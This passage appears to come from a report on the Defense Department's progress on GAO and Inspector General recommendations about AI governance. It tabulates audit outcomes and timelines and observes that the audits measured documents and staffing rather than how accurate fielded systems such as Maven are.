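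By April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, the department had completed 35 of the plan's 64 lines of effort, or about 55%. That is substantial progress for a plan without a dedicated budget, but the count gives each line equal weight, even though appointing a Responsible AI lead is much easier than building tools that work on secret networks.

GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and deal with its staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but GAO has not announced a completion date for either. Separately, the AI office's policy branch is running "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare particular uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. Another branch of the office intends to gather lessons from across the department.

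### What became of the recommendations

The table lists each audit's main recommendations and what is publicly known about their status. Some status notes are older than others, so the department may have since completed some of the open items.

| Audit | Main recommendations | Department's response | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General, June 2020 | Define AI, count projects, share data, fix security weaknesses | Agreed with most; eight unresolved at first | 31 of 34 |
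| GAO, March 2022 | Complete strategies, a full inventory, clear roles | Agreed | 6 of 7 |
| GAO, June 2023 | Guidance on buying AI, for the department and three services | Agreed | 0 of 4 |
| GAO, December 2023 | Identify the AI workforce and align staffing plans | Partly agreed | 0 of 3; one partially addressed |
| Inspector General, November 2024 | Finish the strategy's implementation plan, the charter and its instruction | Neither agreed nor disagreed | 1 of 2 |
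| GAO, April 2026 | Collect and share lessons from AI purchases | Agreed | 0 of 1 |
| GAO, October 2026 | Charter the council; address staffing needs | Agreed | 0 of 2 |

In total, the department has carried out 38 of 53 recommendations, or 72%. This counts one recommendation to the department from the April 2026 audit, which covered several agencies. The department completed 24 of the 27 security recommendations from 2020, which raises the average. It completed 14 of the 26 governance recommendations, or 14 of 23 without the three from 2026, which are still new. It had not fully carried out any of the seven that GAO made in 2023.

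The department's agreement with a recommendation did not reliably predict whether it would act. It agreed with all four recommendations on buying AI, but there is no record that it has completed any of them. The AI office would not take a position on two others, and the Inspector General closed one of those.

Where dates are available, the work usually took about one and a half to two years. After GAO's 2022 audit, the department took 17 months to issue the memo on terms, 19 months to issue the new strategy and 24 months to issue its implementation guidance. None of these documents required a new invention or a test range. AI models changed a great deal over the same period, and guidance that takes two years to write may describe technology that programs no longer use.

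The department has also been slow to act on recommendations outside AI. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reports that it carried out 15 of 90 high-priority recommendations in about a year. That list makes the department look slower than it is, because it contains only recommendations that were still open and omits those fixed quickly. Still, the figure suggests that AI officials were not unusually resistant. Repeated reorganization made their task harder, since each move forced them to revise charters and roles they had only just agreed on.

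In October 2026 GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out its older recommendations on AI collaboration and the workforce, a step auditors take when they have failed to persuade an agency. Congress has already made similar advice a legal duty. Section 1533 of the December 2025 defense act calls for a framework for assessing AI models and a process for reviewing and approving particular uses, according to the advocacy group ARI. An approval process would be a stronger check than anything in the Responsible AI program if the department gives the approvers real power to refuse.

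### What the auditors measured

The auditors mostly compared the department's documents with other documents. They checked whether a strategy had all the recommended parts, whether an office had its charter, and how many posts or assignments were complete. Their evidence came mainly from interviews, policies and survey answers. The main exception was the Inspector General's 2020 security review, which examined controls on actual networks and found faults an attacker could have used.

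As far as the public record shows, none of the seven reports gives an error rate for a military AI system. They don't show how often Maven mislabels a vehicle or whether analysts notice. The department could carry out all 53 recommendations and still field a classifier that fails in snow. Capable engineers and testers could also produce a good one even if the department ignored most of the recommendations.

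The auditors reported on guidance partly because Congress had asked them to review it. Staffing and policy also affect safety indirectly. For example, a program is unlikely to keep good records of its training data if nobody has told its manager to ask for them. It is much easier to verify that a charter is missing than that staff lack a habit of skepticism. Auditors might also lack the specialists to judge a targeting model, and the operational test office already had that job, though it had less capacity to do it after the 2025 cuts.

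GAO has examined AI more closely outside the Defense Department. At the Department of Homeland Security, its auditors compared a working cybersecurity system, which detects personal information, with 11 recommended practices. OrangeSlices AI, a site that covers government contracting, reports that the department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. The department had not documented where the data used to develop the system came from, or assessed whether the data were reliable. The audit checked practices rather than performance, but it covered data problems, which are a likely cause of failure. GAO could ask the same questions about a classifier that detects tanks.

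On February 11, 2026, the Inspector General issued a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, the department's best-known AI system. The entire report is secret, and DoD OIG (2026) states that no redacted version is available, so the public cannot tell whether it covers accuracy or only budgets and management.

DoW OIG's *Project Announcement* (2026), dated June 29, opened a follow-up evaluation on AI recommendations. The public may learn more from that evaluation, but no results had appeared by early December.
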